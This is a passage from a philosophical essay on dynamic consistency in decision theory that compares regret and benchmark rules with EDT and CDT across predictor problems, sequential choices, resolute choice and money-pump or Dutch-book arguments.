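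This conflicts with another principle that Gallow discusses. If you may leave an option behind when you choose from the whole list, you should also be free to turn it down when it is offered first, provided that you will stay rational, keep the same desires and learn nothing unexpected. The regret rule requires you to leave Q behind when you choose from the full list, but it can require you to take Q in the sequence.

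### Paying to keep to the plan

Now suppose that at the outset someone offers, for a fee, to make sure you take P after passing. Paying and then taking P gives you the same evidence about the prediction as taking P without paying, because the predictor forecast only your final box.

If the benchmark includes all three boxes, P scores −50 without the fee. A fee of $m lowers your payoff by $m in every state, so paying it to bind yourself to P scores −50 − m. Without the offer you would end up with R, which scores −95, so you should pay any fee below $45. If the benchmark excludes the free version of P because you wouldn't carry it out, the limit is about $44.

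But you could pass and then take P without paying, which would leave you better off by the whole fee in every state. Under the rule, you therefore pay up to $45 for something you can already do, because you know you won't do it when the time comes.

You would also pay under the other rules. If the benchmark is the plain average of the original three boxes, you would pay up to about $22. Under Gallow's procedure, you would pay up to $25, provided you compare paying for P with only the plans you would carry out.

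A large fee makes things worse for regret. Suppose the fee is $40. If you end up with R, you should expect R to be worth $5 and P to be worth −$25 after the fee. If you pay and end up with P, you should expect to have lost $25, and that R would have been worth $40. So R without the fee looks better than P with it, whichever you suppose you take. The same holds for any fee above $10.

You would still pay the $40 because Q probably holds $100 if you end up with R, which counts heavily against R. But that is a reason to prefer Q to R, and it is hard to see how it could also be a reason to pay for P.

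### Irrational, or only facing a different problem?

Paying to restrict your later choices can be reasonable. You might give a friend your car keys before a party because you expect to want them back when your judgment is worse. In the sequence with P, Q and R, you have no such reason, because your later self wants the same money, has the same evidence and follows the same rule. If the rule is right, you are paying to prevent yourself from choosing rationally.

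Wedgwood can reply that the later self you are protecting yourself from faces a different choice. At first you choose among three boxes, and R is a poor choice because of what Q might hold. Later you choose between two, and R is the better one. Each choice is right for the options available at the time, and judging either by the other's benchmark would be a mistake.

But Wedgwood also accepts a second principle, about reasoning within a single situation. If you consider only some of your options, you should rank them as you would if you considered all of them. His rule satisfies this principle because the benchmark stays the same whichever options you consider. If at the outset you rule out Q in your head and then compare P with R, the benchmark still includes Q, and you should prefer P. If you instead say "pass" aloud and then compare P with R, you should prefer R. You have the same boxes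 in front of you in both cases, and in both you have decided against Q. It seems odd that your preference between P and R should depend on whether you have told anyone.

Unexpected offers are also a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the "money pump", in which someone with circular preferences among three computers pays a dollar for each of three trades and ends up with the computer he started with. The regret rule never produces a circular ranking of any one list, but a series of unexpected offers can still have the same result. Suppose you hold R, and someone offers to swap it for Q if you pay a dollar, with no other trades available. Under the rule, you should accept. If you then get an unexpected offer to swap Q for P on the same terms, and then another to swap P for R, you should accept those too. You would then have R again and be $3 poorer.

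None of this is special to benchmark rules. Gallow shows that a weak principle, which most two-boxers accept, has similar results. It says only that if one of two options looks better than the other whichever you choose, you should choose it. In his example, there are three boxes, A, B and C, and the predictor is right 80% of the time:

| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
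| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

You tell an assistant to take A. The assistant says that C is no longer available and offers to take B instead for $60. With only A and B left, you should expect B to be worth $70 more than A whichever you end up with, so you pay. But each box is worth $0 on average if you take it, so you lose $60 on average, and you could have asked for B to begin with. If you had, the assistant would have offered you C for $60, and if you had asked for C, it would have offered you A for $60, and knowing this in advance doesn't help.

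As Gallow accepts, you can't excuse ending up poorer here the way two-boxers usually do, by saying that the predictor left you less money. Someone who asks for B at the start and refuses to switch finds exactly what you find in B, and keeps the $60. The same is true of someone who declines Q and then takes P without paying to be sure of it.

A follower of EDT is indifferent among A, B and C, and wouldn't pay the assistant anything. Gallow replies that EDT's followers end up predictably poorer in other sequences. That is a reason not to prefer EDT on the strength of this example alone, but it doesn't make paying the $60 any more sensible.

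His main defence is that people who can't bind themselves are like a series of separate agents, one for each moment. Villagers can ruin a shared pasture when each grazes as many animals as is individually best, though none of them is being irrational. In the same way, your earlier and later selves can each choose rationally and still leave you worse off. The loss shows that you can't coordinate with yourself, but it is no evidence that either choice was wrong.

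The comparison works well for people whose desires change, but less well for the choice among P, Q and R. The villagers ruin the pasture because each wants the profit from his own animals. Your two selves want the same dollars for the same person, and they know the same facts about where those dollars might be. They disagree about P and R only because one of them can still take Q, which neither thinks is the best box. If two business partners who shared a bank account disagreed for that reason, and one paid $45 to stop the other from acting, you would suspect the method they both used to choose.

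## How new information can overturn a plan, and what restores consistency

Learning something new can also overturn a plan, even when every option stays available. Suppose a predictor has forecast which of two boxes, A or B, you will end up with, and has filled them in one of three ways. Before you choose, someone will tell you whether the boxes hold different amounts, but not which holds more.

| | Boxes equal | A holds $10 more | B holds $8 more |
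|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if you take A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Probability if you take B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Your choice makes no difference if the boxes are equal, so we can just compare the plan of taking A whatever you hear with the plan of taking B whatever you hear. We calculated the scores below ourselves, using the midpoint benchmark.

| | Before you hear | After hearing that the boxes differ | After hearing that they are equal |
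|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3.6 | 4 | 0 |

At first, A has one chance in ten of being $5 above the midpoint, and B has nine chances in ten of being $4 above it, so the rule favours B. If you then hear that the boxes differ, you can be certain that A holds $10 more than B if you take A, and that B holds $8 more than A if you take B, so the rule now favours A. The rule therefore favours B before you hear anything, even though nothing you could hear would make it favour B afterwards.

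Regret can't guide the choice here, because whichever box you take turns out to be the better one. But suppose the box you take is likely to be the poorer one, so that A holds $10 less than B where it held $10 more, and B holds $8 less than A where it held $8 more. The expected regret is then 1 for A and 7.2 for B at the outset, and 10 for A and 8 for B once you know that the boxes differ. Minimizing regret therefore favors A at first and B after you learn this. Gallow's pairwise comparison, which is always twice the midpoint difference, reverses too.

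The reversal happens because the news was much more likely under one choice than the other. At first, the rule multiplies A's advantage by 0.1 and B's by 0.9. Learning that the boxes differ removes both factors. If the news had been equally likely under both choices, both scores would have grown in the same proportion and kept their order.

Earlier, the midpoint rule agreed with CDT at even odds. But if someone who starts at even odds learns that the boxes differ, that evidence should make her 90% sure that she will take B. CDT still favours B at that point. The midpoint rule in effect puts her back at even odds after the news. This reset lets the rule ignore her guesses about her own choice, but here it also makes the rule inconsistent.

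### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage made a principle about such cases part of his theory of rational choice. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* gives a version of it. Suppose your choice can't affect whether E is true, and A and B would be equally rational if E were false. Then A is at least as rational as B if and only if it is at least as rational supposing that E is true. For example, if someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight, you can decide as though it won't, because nobody will collect if it does.

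A weak version of the principle applies only when A and B have the same outcome if E is false. The midpoint rule violates even this version in the two-box case. The boxes pay the same if they are equal, and the rule favours A supposing that they differ, so the principle requires it to favour A from the start, but it does not.

A defender can say that taking A is a sign that your choice makes no difference, and that the rule was meant to count this kind of evidence. But this fits poorly with Wedgwood's reason for the rule, that only differences between options within a state matter. Given that reason, you would expect a state with no differences to have no effect on the comparison. The rule gives both boxes a surplus of zero in that state, but the state's probability still reduces A's score far more than B's.

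### Gallow's proof

Other rules are like the midpoint rule in this respect. Gallow calls a theory *stable* if it ranks all the options without cycles, using only the value of each option in each state and the probability of each state given each option. Your guesses about what you will do therefore can't change a stable theory's verdicts. EDT and all the benchmark rules except the choice-weighted one are stable. CDT isn't, which troubles Gallow because an option that CDT permits can become impermissible as soon as you choose it.

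He then shows that no plausible stable theory satisfies even the weak principle. One of his assumptions is that someone who is neutral about risk treats a 50% chance of $100 like a certain $50, so that only the average value of each option, given each choice, matters. From this and the weak principle he derives a rule about rescaling. Suppose choosing A makes it likely that you are in a state where every option pays the same. Under the weak principle, you should ignore that state, but including it shrinks all the differences you would expect between the options given A. So shrinking those differences, while leaving the ones given B unchanged, can't affect which option is rational.

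That has a consequence for the Psychopath Button that Gallow doesn't draw. If Paul presses, he ends up 90 worse off than if he hadn't, and if he doesn't press, he misses out on 10. Rescaling lets you shrink the 90 to 10. Whichever option he chooses is then 10 worse than the other, so a stable theory has no basis for preferring either. So if you think Paul shouldn't press because 90 is more than 10, and you want a verdict that doesn't depend on what he expects to do, you have to give up the weak principle.

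The contradiction itself takes three options. Here is Gallow's case with the prize set at $60. One of three boxes holds the money:

| | Prize in A | Prize in B | Prize in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if you take A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Probability if you take B | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Probability if you take C | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

1. Each box is related to the other two in the same way, so a stable theory must rank all three equally.
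2. If the prize is in C, A and B both pay nothing. By the weak principle, A and B must therefore also tie supposing that the prize isn't in C.
3. On that supposition, if you take A, you should expect A to be worth $24 and B $36. If you take B, you should expect A to be worth $20 and B $40. If you take C, the figures are $45 and $15.
4. C is certainly empty, and both other boxes are worth more than that whichever you take. Gallow assumes that you can cross off an option as hopeless as this and choose as though it weren't there.
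5. Only A and B are left. A is worth at most $24 and B at least $36, so B is better, which contradicts the tie.

The full principle fails even with only two options. In a symmetrical choice between boxes A and B, the box you take is empty and the one you leave holds $1. If we add an unlikely state, equally probable whichever box you take, in which A holds $1 and B is empty, the full principle implies that A is better. But rescaling turns the new choice back into the symmetrical one, where neither box is better.

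CDT avoids the problem because the fourth step fails under it. Suppose someone starts out thinking she has a one-third chance of taking each box, then learns that C is empty. She still thinks she has a one-third chance of taking C. With the updated probabilities, A and B are each worth $30 under CDT, so they remain tied. But the tie depends on what she would believe if she took a box she knows is empty.

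Gallow gives a starker example of this problem for CDT. Door P pays $100, door X loses you $100, and door Q contains $101 if a perfect predictor expected you to choose X and nothing otherwise. If you currently think you will choose X, CDT requires you to choose Q. But you have no reason to choose X, and Q contains nothing unless you do.

Gallow concludes that you have to either accept instability or give up the sure-thing principle. He doesn't argue for either option in the proof, though his own theory gives up the principle. Giving it up is easier to accept in the three-box case, since B does look better than A once C is ruled out. It is harder to accept in the two-box case, where you know from the start that your choice matters only if the boxes differ.

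### Foreseeing the switch

One remedy is to predict your later choice and plan around it. This didn't save the plan to take P in the sequence where you could either take box Q, or pass and then choose between P and R.

In the two-box case, you have no earlier choice to adjust unless you can avoid the news. Suppose you can cover your ears. If you do, you will take B, and if you listen and hear that the boxes differ, you will take A. Under the midpoint rule, covering your ears beats listening by 3.6 to 0.5. By this report's calculation, you should pay up to $3.10 to avoid hearing free, accurate information, even though you could listen and still take B.

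According to *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023), it is well known that both CDT and EDT can also forbid you to gather free evidence when gathering it is itself evidence about the state of the world. So the fact that a benchmark rule can lead you to turn down free evidence is no reason to prefer either theory to it.

Foresight is more useful when someone is trying to lead you into a series of losing bets. *A mistake in dynamic coherence arguments?* (Skyrms, 2016) discusses the philosopher Patrick Maher's objection that a person who sees such a series coming will refuse to start. But refusing works only if the first step is optional and refusing it carries no penalty. Foresight also lets you predict what your later self will do without making the two of you agree.

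### Sticking to the plan

Another remedy is to rank whole plans at the start and then carry out the best one, even if the rule would later favour something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. It works in both cases. You pass on Q and then take P, and you take B even after hearing that the boxes differ.

But you have to know when the outset was. Two people could have the same evidence about the two boxes, though one first thought about her choice before hearing that the boxes differ and the other only afterwards. The first should then take B and the second A. The first also has to pass over an option that her own rule now ranks higher, only because the rule once ranked it lower.

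*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) raises a similar problem for a version of CDT that follows the policy you would have committed to in advance. Suppose that on Thursday you decide whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor examines you, and on Saturday you face Newcomb's problem. On Thursday you can still influence the prediction, so the best policy from that point is to take one box. If you had no decision to make about the peppermint, your first decision would come after the prediction, and the best policy would be to take both boxes.

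A benchmark rule applied to plans has the same difficulty. Requiring that a plan start only once the states are fixed keeps two-boxing, but it doesn't help with the two boxes, which the predictor filled before either person thought about them.

### Keeping lost options in the benchmark

You could instead keep the benchmark unchanged when an option disappears. In the sequence with P, Q and R, you would still include Q in the benchmark after passing on it. P then keeps its original regret of 50 and R its regret of 95, so you take P as planned. In the two-box case, no option disappears, so this remedy changes nothing.

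Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung study the remedy in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*. In their main example, a student has an exam in two days and chooses by the largest regret she could have. She can study on both days, play and then study, or play on both days. These payoffs are this report's own, chosen to fit their conditions:

| | Exam is hard | Exam is easy | Largest regret at the outset | Largest regret on day two, ignoring the lost option |
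|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 9 | 0 | 7 | |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Play both days | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

She plays on the first day, intending to study on the second. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that option from the comparison, playing again has the smaller regret, so she never studies. If she keeps it, studying still has a regret of 5 and playing a regret of 7, so she studies.

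Halpern and Leung prove that if you keep every original option in the benchmark and learn nothing along the way, minimising regret never makes you abandon a plan that was best at the outset. This is because the scores stay the same while the list of options gets shorter, and an option that was best on a longer list is still best on a shorter one.

They also show why you can't in general ignore the options you have lost. Suppose you have turned down an option and must now choose between f, worth 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and g, worth 2.1 and 1. If the option you turned down was worth 3 and 0, the best plan was to choose g next. If it was worth 0 and 3, the best plan was to choose f. If you forget what you turned down, you can't tell these cases apart, so you will make the same choice in both and abandon the plan in one of them.

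Halpern and Leung consider people who are unsure which probabilities are right and so use several sets of them, with different weights. Such a person can reverse her plan after learning something, even if she keeps every option, unless her beliefs meet a further condition. Someone who uses only one set of probabilities always meets it.

These results are for a setting without a predictor, where the state is fixed before you act and your plan is no evidence about which state it is. The proof about lost options still applies to P, Q and R, because it requires only that the scores stay the same. The guarantee about learning doesn't apply to the two boxes, because there you have one set of probabilities if you take A and another if you take B, and the news changes each set separately.

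Even where the remedy works, it has a drawback. After you pass on Q, you can't have it, and its contents don't affect what you will find in P or R. People do sometimes regret lost opportunities, but how they feel doesn't determine how far back to count them. Halpern and Leung suggest that recently lost options might count for more than those lost long ago.

It can also be unclear what a lost option was worth. Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, imagine someone who studied economics and wonders whether he should have studied philosophy. How much he regrets his choice depends on the career he would have chosen as a philosopher, which depends in turn on how much he would have regretted not studying economics. They treat his possible selves as players in a game and look for an equilibrium between them. The worth of Q is clear only because taking Q ends the sequence.

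Consistency isn't always to your advantage, either. In Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, there is a case with two buttons that you can press or leave alone, one after the other. A perfect predictor set the payoffs:

| | Predicted: press only the first | Predicted: anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
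| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

At first, pressing both buttons is the only ratifiable plan. If you pressed only the first, you would get $12 but know that pressing neither would have paid $15. Once you have pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer possible, so stopping there becomes ratifiable too. If you follow a rule that picks the best ratifiable option, you now stop and get $12. If you had kept the lost $15 in the comparison, you would have pressed the second button as planned and received $10.

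### EDT and CDT in the same sequences

As before, EDT continues to recommend P after you pass on Q. In the two-box case, its recommendation depends on the total amount in the boxes, which the midpoint rule doesn't use. Suppose that when the boxes hold different amounts, the one with less is empty. The table gives this report's own calculations. Those for CDT assume that you start out equally likely to choose any option and then update on what you learn, including that you have passed on Q.

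| | P, Q and R at the outset | After passing on Q | A and B at the outset | After hearing that they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, if equal boxes are both empty | P | P | B | A |
| EDT, if equal boxes hold $20 each | P | P | A | A |
| CDT | P | R | B | B |

If equal boxes hold less than $7.75 each, EDT reverses its recommendation, as the midpoint rule does. If they hold more, taking A is good news from the start, and EDT's recommendation stays the same. So EDT also violates the sure-thing principle, but not in every case where a benchmark rule does.

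CDT obeys the principle and doesn't reverse in the two-box case, but its ranking of P and R does reverse when you pass on Q. At even odds, it values P at $50 and R at about $17 with all three boxes available, but P at $15 and R at $22.50 once Q is gone. P looked good mainly because it would hold $150 if you were going to take Q, and passing makes you certain that you won't.

EDT also reverses itself in a well-known case. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Before you look, EDT recommends committing yourself to one box, and paying to do so if necessary. After you look, it recommends taking both, because you now know what they contain. The midpoint rule recommends taking both boxes before and after you look.

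### Taking money from causal decision theorists

An inconsistency seems worse if someone can profit from it. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who offers you two boxes for $1 each. You may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she expected you not to buy, and her predictions are 75% reliable. She can foresee any randomising you do.

Whichever box you buy has only a 25% chance of holding the $3, so you lose 25 cents on average, and EDT recommends buying nothing. But she left at most one box empty, so given your beliefs before choosing, at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of holding the money. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected gain of at least 50 cents after the price, so CDT recommends buying it.

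In an extended version of the example, the seller makes an earlier offer. On Monday, after making her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if you pay her 20 cents. If you follow CDT, you pay because you foresee that you will buy a box on Tuesday and expect to lose 25 cents by doing so. You are then certain to lose 20 cents, although you could have refused both offers and lost nothing. A series of deals that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

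Some of the benchmark rules still recommend buying a box. This report calculated the figures below by assuming that the seller's errors are evenly spread. The plain average scores each box at about −0.71 and buying nothing at −1.08, so it recommends buying. Gallow's procedure does too, since buying either box beats buying nothing by about 1.38. If you buy nothing, you can be fairly confident that both boxes were full, which counts heavily against refusing under both rules. If opting out is no evidence about the prediction, both rules also lead you to pay the 20 cents on Monday. The regret rule recommends buying nothing, which has a regret of 2, compared with 2.25 for buying either box. It does so only because the best option is worth $2 in every state, which makes the regret rule agree with EDT.

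### Replies on behalf of CDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer respond to the objections they expect. A causal decision theorist could deny that anyone can predict her well enough. But by adjusting the prize, the seller can profit from any prediction that is better than chance, and most people are that predictable. A buyer who tosses a coin would be safe in the original version, but the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever she expects the buyer to toss one. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help either, because neither buying nor refusing is ratifiable.

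One could also reply that CDT was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer think few people will find this reply attractive, since the sale closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best.

They are more sympathetic to changing the theory. If you don't have a single set of probabilities, you might judge each box by the least favourable probabilities you take seriously. You would then buy neither box, but you would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better whatever the probabilities are.

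Arif Ahmed gives the most developed defence, but for a different case. He argues that if you should never make a choice you know to be worse than some alternative, the same should apply to a sequence of choices. In his Newcomb Insurance problem, an opaque box holds $100 if a near-perfect predictor expected you to take only that box. The other box is empty. After choosing, you must bet on whether the prediction was right.

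| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When you bet, you should bet that the prediction was right. CDT therefore leads you to the first or third row, depending on what you think the predictor expected. But the last row beats the first in both columns, and the second beats the third.

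In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts this but denies that it is a flaw. Like Gallow, he treats your later self as a separate agent, whose bet you can't directly control when you choose how many boxes to take. To get from the first row to the last, you would have to change both choices.

The plain average and regret rules do quite well here. With a perfect predictor, both permit only the first and third rows, whether you choose among whole plans or one step at a time. These plans are dominated, but if you follow either rule you will carry out the plan you chose.

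In response to Schwarz's later post, a commenter called Dmitri, evidently Gallow, raises the case in which you pay $60 to swap one of three boxes for another. Schwarz first answers that if no plan is ratifiable, you can't rationally choose one and have to stay undecided. He says you have no reason to pay for the swap if the predictor can't foresee how the indecision ends. If she can, he agrees that you should pay, and he calls the case worrying.

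His defence also doesn't fully answer Oesterheld and Conitzer. They agree that your point of view can reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, you lose your influence over the prediction once the predictor has made it, and if the boxes are transparent, you learn what is in them by looking. But nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The original sale also involves only one choice, so treating your later self as another person can't explain the expected loss.

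Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces the problem to how CDT treats evidence. When you choose, CDT ignores what an option indicates about things it doesn't cause. After you have chosen, CDT takes that evidence into account in your next decision. The benchmark rules use the evidence from the start, so it is disappointing that two of them still recommend buying a box.

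It isn't clear how much a guaranteed loss should count. Abram Demski, writing on the AI Alignment Forum about a related argument, says EDT and CDT are both dynamically inconsistent but only CDT is open to this kind of Dutch book. He isn't sure how persuasive that should be. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, doubts that rationality requires consistency over time at all. He relies on Brian Hedden's version of the idea that your earlier and later selves are separate agents.

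Perhaps no theory avoids the problem completely. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions about belief behind the objections to EDT and CDT would support the same objections to any theory that satisfies two attractive postulates. If that is right, a reversal can't by itself decide between a benchmark rule and its rivals. It matters more whether you can defend each verdict on the evidence you had at the time. You can with the two boxes, because the news changes what you know. It is much harder with P and R, where you have learned only that you did what you had planned.
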